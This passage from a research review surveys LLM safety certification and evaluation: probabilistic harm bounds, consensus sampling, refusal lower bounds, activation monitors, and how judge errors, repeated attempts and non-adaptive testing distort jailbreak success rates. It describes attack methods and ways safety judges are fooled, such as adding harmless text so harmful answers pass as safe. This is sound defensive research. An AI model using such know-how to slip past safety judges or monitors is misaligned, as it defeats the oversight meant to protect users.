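Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, concentrate on harmful responses that are too rare to find by sampling. One of the authors, Alessandro Abate, works in Oxford's Department of Computer Science, which is separate from Torr's department. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, a standard statistical method gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, with 95% confidence, of

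1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 12 harmless responses this is 26%, and for 100 it is 3.6%. The lower bound stays at zero.

Nazeri and colleagues raise the lower bound by searching the tree of possible responses, in which each branch adds a token. They follow branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. Once a partial response counts as harmful, so does every continuation, so the search adds the partial response's probability to the total. This total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response, even if the activations are a poor guide to harmful answers.

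With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses from Llama 3.2 3B to one test prompt. At one setting, the search showed that the probability of harm was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷, while the upper bound from sampling was 4.9%, so the true value could be anywhere in between. The search can prove that a model isn't perfectly safe, but not that the risk is low. The test for harm was only whether the response contained a word from a short list.

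Neither method covers an attacker who can choose any prompt. *Lumos* (2025) partly addresses this by randomly sampling 50 jailbreaks for each request. For six of ten requests to Llama 3.2 3B, the certified probability of a safe response had a lower bound between 53% and 68% and an upper bound of 100%. An attacker who searches for the best jailbreak could succeed more often than one who picks at random. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee for a judge model holds only if future requests resemble those used to calibrate it, and doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

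*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses rejection sampling, as VALID does, but with several full models instead of a guide. The system takes a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all their probabilities)

The method declines to answer after R rejections. In each round, the chance of returning a given response is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. Summed over all harmful responses, the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound covers harmful responses that are each unlikely, without needing a list of them. But the models all respond to the user's prompt, so a jailbreak that works on most of them would make the bound useless. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method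 as too fragile and impractical to deploy, and proposes a version that identifies which models are unsafe for a task.

Any system that reduces risk only by withholding answers has to refuse some of the time. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a model's average risk is μ and the answers it gives must have an average risk of at most α, then

P(refusal) ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

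If 20% of a model's answers are bad and no more than 5% of the answers the system gives may be bad, the system must refuse at least 16% of the time, even if it can identify every bad answer. If a jailbreak makes every answer bad, the system must refuse every time.

### Training and monitoring without a guarantee

The group has also worked on safety methods that come with no certificate but cover harmful requests in general. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, train a model on pairs of responses to balance safety and helpfulness. Simply mixing safety data with helpfulness data can teach contradictory lessons, since refusing everything is safe and answering everything is helpful. Their method, BFPO, gives each pair a target that depends on which responses are safe:

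| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive target trains the model to prefer the more helpful response, and a negative target trains it to prefer the less helpful one. Helpful instructions for something harmful therefore rank last.

Mistral 7B, trained with BFPO on a mixture of both kinds of data, gave harmless responses to 95.2% of the test prompts, compared with 39.7% for DPO and 89.8% for IPO, a related method. Its helpfulness score was 13.3, compared with 14.7 for DPO and 13.2 for IPO. BFPO therefore made the model much safer than DPO did, though slightly less helpful, and improved only modestly on IPO.

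Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a monitor that detects harmful requests from a model's activations. A linear probe, the usual low-compute monitor, calculates a weighted sum of the activations. Their monitor starts with the same sum and adds terms that multiply up to five activations together, but only while the answer is uncertain. On Gemma 3, this often matched the accuracy of calculating every term while using only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe.

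The extra terms helped only slightly. On four models, the full monitor's F1 score, which falls when it misses harmful requests or raises false alarms, was between 84.5 and 88.9 out of 100. That was 0.04 to 1.4 points higher than the linear probe's score. Adding terms sometimes made the results worse. The test set contained many adversarial prompts, but nobody had written them to fool this monitor.

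## How far can reported attack success rates be trusted?

A program can count an image classifier's mistakes by checking labels, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful requires judgement. Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Even so, 20 of the 28 jailbreak studies and benchmarks that *SoK* (2026) surveyed evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

### Ten answers, four success rates

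Suppose an attacker alters an image to make a model write one particular sentence of agreement, then sends the image with ten harmful requests. The model refused all ten with the original image. The outputs below are invented, but researchers use all four criteria.

| Output with the altered image | Number | Any change | Any compliance (no refusal) | Exact match to target | Usable harmful content |
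|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same refusal as before | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Refusal in new words | 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Garbled or off-topic text | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agreement, then vague or wrong advice | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Target sentence and nothing else | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Working instructions | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Success rate** | | **90%** | **70%** | **20%** | **10%** |

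The two exact matches contain no instructions, and the one dangerous answer doesn't match the target. An attack could therefore do well on either of the last two criteria and fail completely on the other.

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a judge model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first of the eight attacks by the first criterion and last by the second. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for scoring were just the request translated back into English.

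A third method, a trained classifier, put this attack's success rate at 62.7%. The classifier's rates didn't always fall between those of the other two methods. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, it gave 0%, while the judge model gave 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked their judge against human labels, so their results show that the criteria give different results, but not which one is right.

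### How many tries did the attacker get?

Most studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a single jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took the number 392 from a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but they had 392 answers per request to choose from with their method and only one with the rival.

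Repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer without any attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once, unchanged, their judge found no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%. A fair test of a jailbreak should therefore include as many attempts with the plain request as with the attack.

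### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some harmful answers, and they flag some harmless ones. If α is the true success rate, m the share of harmful answers the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers it flags, the expected reported rate is

(1 − m) · α + f · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. On the first model, it misses 24% of the harmful answers and flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it misses 10% and flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Using the same judge for both models and knowing its overall accuracy don't prevent this error.

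*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily four open judge models miss harm. Francisco Eiras had earlier led the Oxford group's study of fine-tuning, but all four authors listed the company Dynamo AI as their affiliation, and neither Torr nor Bibi took part. The test used 100 answers from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. Another language model then rewrote the answers in different styles. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time.

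The researchers also added harmless text to the answers without removing the harmful content. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each judge labelled safe.

| Judge | Original | News style | Story style | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 52 | 70 | 28 | 90 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
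| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

Style most affected the HarmBench classifier, whose miss rate rose by 24 percentage points when the answers became stories. That is 12 more misses, as there were only 50 harmful answers. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, classified every harmful answer as safe once the researchers added harmless text. It was the only judge to fail completely in these tests, although the researchers' summary says "some judges" did. The HarmBench classifier missed 94% of the harmful answers when the added text was much longer.

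The researchers added this text by hand. They think an attacker could make a model produce it, but they didn't test that.

### Judges that raise false alarms

Leo Schwinn and colleagues found mistakes in the other direction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. They then compared four judges with the human labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

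This result greatly understates how accurate the four judges would have been on everything the models wrote. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the output.

But the flagged answers determine the success rate. Schwinn and colleagues count 1,437 of the 6,642 as truly harmful, which is 22%, although they print 78% beside that number. If a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, only 22 of those are harmful, and it makes no other mistakes, it is right 92% of the time. Yet the measured success rate is 10%, when the true rate is 2.2%.

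Attacks that try many times benefit most from false alarms, because a single one can make a failed request count as a success. One attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request looked like the best of those compared on Gemma 3 1B, but it came last after correction for false alarms. Combining several judges didn't fix this, because they often made the same mistakes. Requiring several flagged answers for each request made the results more reliable.

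Even the human labels counted partial compliance as harmful, including instructions that wouldn't work. Telling a judge model to apply a stricter standard may not be enough. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 judge models rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their existing tendencies.

### Disturbing an answer without controlling it

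When an attack uses altered images, it also matters whether the attacker controlled the answer or merely changed it. Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two separately in *VisInject*. They combined two published attacks to hide seven target phrases in seven ordinary pictures, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and asked four small open models harmless questions about the pictures. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the original picture and one to the altered copy.

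| Criterion | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Wording clearly different, by text comparison | 66.4 |
| Substantially different, by a judge model | 46.6 |
| Any content related to the target | 0.756 |
| Target phrase word for word, or nearly so | 0.030 |

The last two rows correspond to 50 pairs and two pairs. Both near-exact matches came from a screenshot of computer code, where the target, a web address, didn't look out of place. Changed wording is a very weak criterion. Every answer from one model, Qwen2-VL, met it, but the judge considered only 56.2% of those answers substantially different.

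The gap is real for this attack, but it doesn't show that images can rarely control a model. Liu and Lao acknowledge that the attack's second stage, which copies the perturbation onto an ordinary picture, loses much of the target text. The attack changed none of BLIP-2's answers, whereas CroPA, which optimizes the final image directly, made the same model write an exact target word 86% of the time. Liu and Lao also checked their judge against another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they sometimes call a "human labeller".

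### What the group's own results depend on

The cross-prompt images and the malicious patches for computer-using agents both had to make the model produce an exact text. This leaves no room to dispute whether an attack succeeded, so the high success rates are strong evidence that the attacker controlled the output. The rates don't show that the attacks caused harm, because a model can write a command that has no effect.

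Exact match is less informative when an attack fails, because an image that made a model write nearly the right command would count the same as one that did nothing. The near-zero transfer rates between models therefore rule out reliable control, but not a weaker effect that a better attack might build on.

Judge models scored the fine-tuning results, so large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. Reformatting harmless training data raised the success rate on one set of harmful instructions from 0% to as much as 84%. By the formula above, a 24-point change in the judge's miss rate can move the reported rate by at most 24 points. Judge error could explain the whole gap only if the judge missed nearly all the harm before the reformatting or flagged a great many harmless answers after it. This is possible, since another team's judge labelled meaningless one-letter replies unsafe,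 but it is unlikely across so many datasets.

Small differences in attack success rates are much less reliable. On a second set of requests, fine-tuning on data in the usual format lowered the attack success rate by one to five points, but fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, and that alone could explain the drop. Teams also disagree over whether maths problems weaken refusals, which is hard to settle from their published rates because each team used a different judge.

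Some of the group's other results don't depend on a judge. The study of images that make a model ramble counted the tokens in the model's output, and the study of safety training used an artificial language in which every request has a known correct answer.

### Do developers test against attackers who know the defence?

Even if the judge makes no errors, a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Research on image classifiers established that testers should design their attacks around the defence, and the group's anti-adversary layer lost its whole advantage when others did so. Language-model researchers were slow to adopt this rule. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to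 each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, checked the successes by hand, so judge errors don't explain the result.

Nasr and colleagues called the testing of language-model defences "strictly *worse*" than testing in the wider field had been a decade earlier. Many developers reused a fixed list of old attacks, which a defence can block without being secure. This is partly because automated attacks on text are slow, expensive and often less effective than skilled people, whereas testers of image models can use PGD, a fast, reliable attack that they can adapt to a new defence. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario the researchers set, and the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

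By 2026 many researchers had accepted that a defence should be tested against attackers who know it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls such adaptive testing "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers of this kind, and identifies the one defence for which the researchers lacked the resources to run a proper adaptive attack.

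Evaluation practice is still uneven. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found in April that most evaluations used fixed attacks. In November, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors only on published attacks, though it acknowledged this limit. Of three AI developers that VentureBeat compared, only Anthropic had published attack success rates over repeated attempts.

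The choice of test still makes a large difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low success rates on fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones, on a set of cases chosen for being vulnerable. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, with success rates in percent:

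| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| New attempts, without access to the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Up to ten attempts, adapted to the replies | 72 | 48 |

The defence cut successful attacks by two-thirds in the fixed test but by only one-third in the adaptive one. Most of the difference appeared even when the attacker couldn't see the replies, which suggests trying new prompts mattered more than learning from failures.

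A few defences do withstand attack. In the April study, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a filter in ordinary code checked each answer for secrets before the user received it, and it let none through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret but has no comparable way to recognise harmful advice.

Two of the group's defences for language models, paraphrase and the activation monitor, need adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The Oxford team ran none, so such an attacker could succeed more often than in the published results. VALID, another of the group's defences, doesn't need an adaptive test because its bound holds for every prompt.
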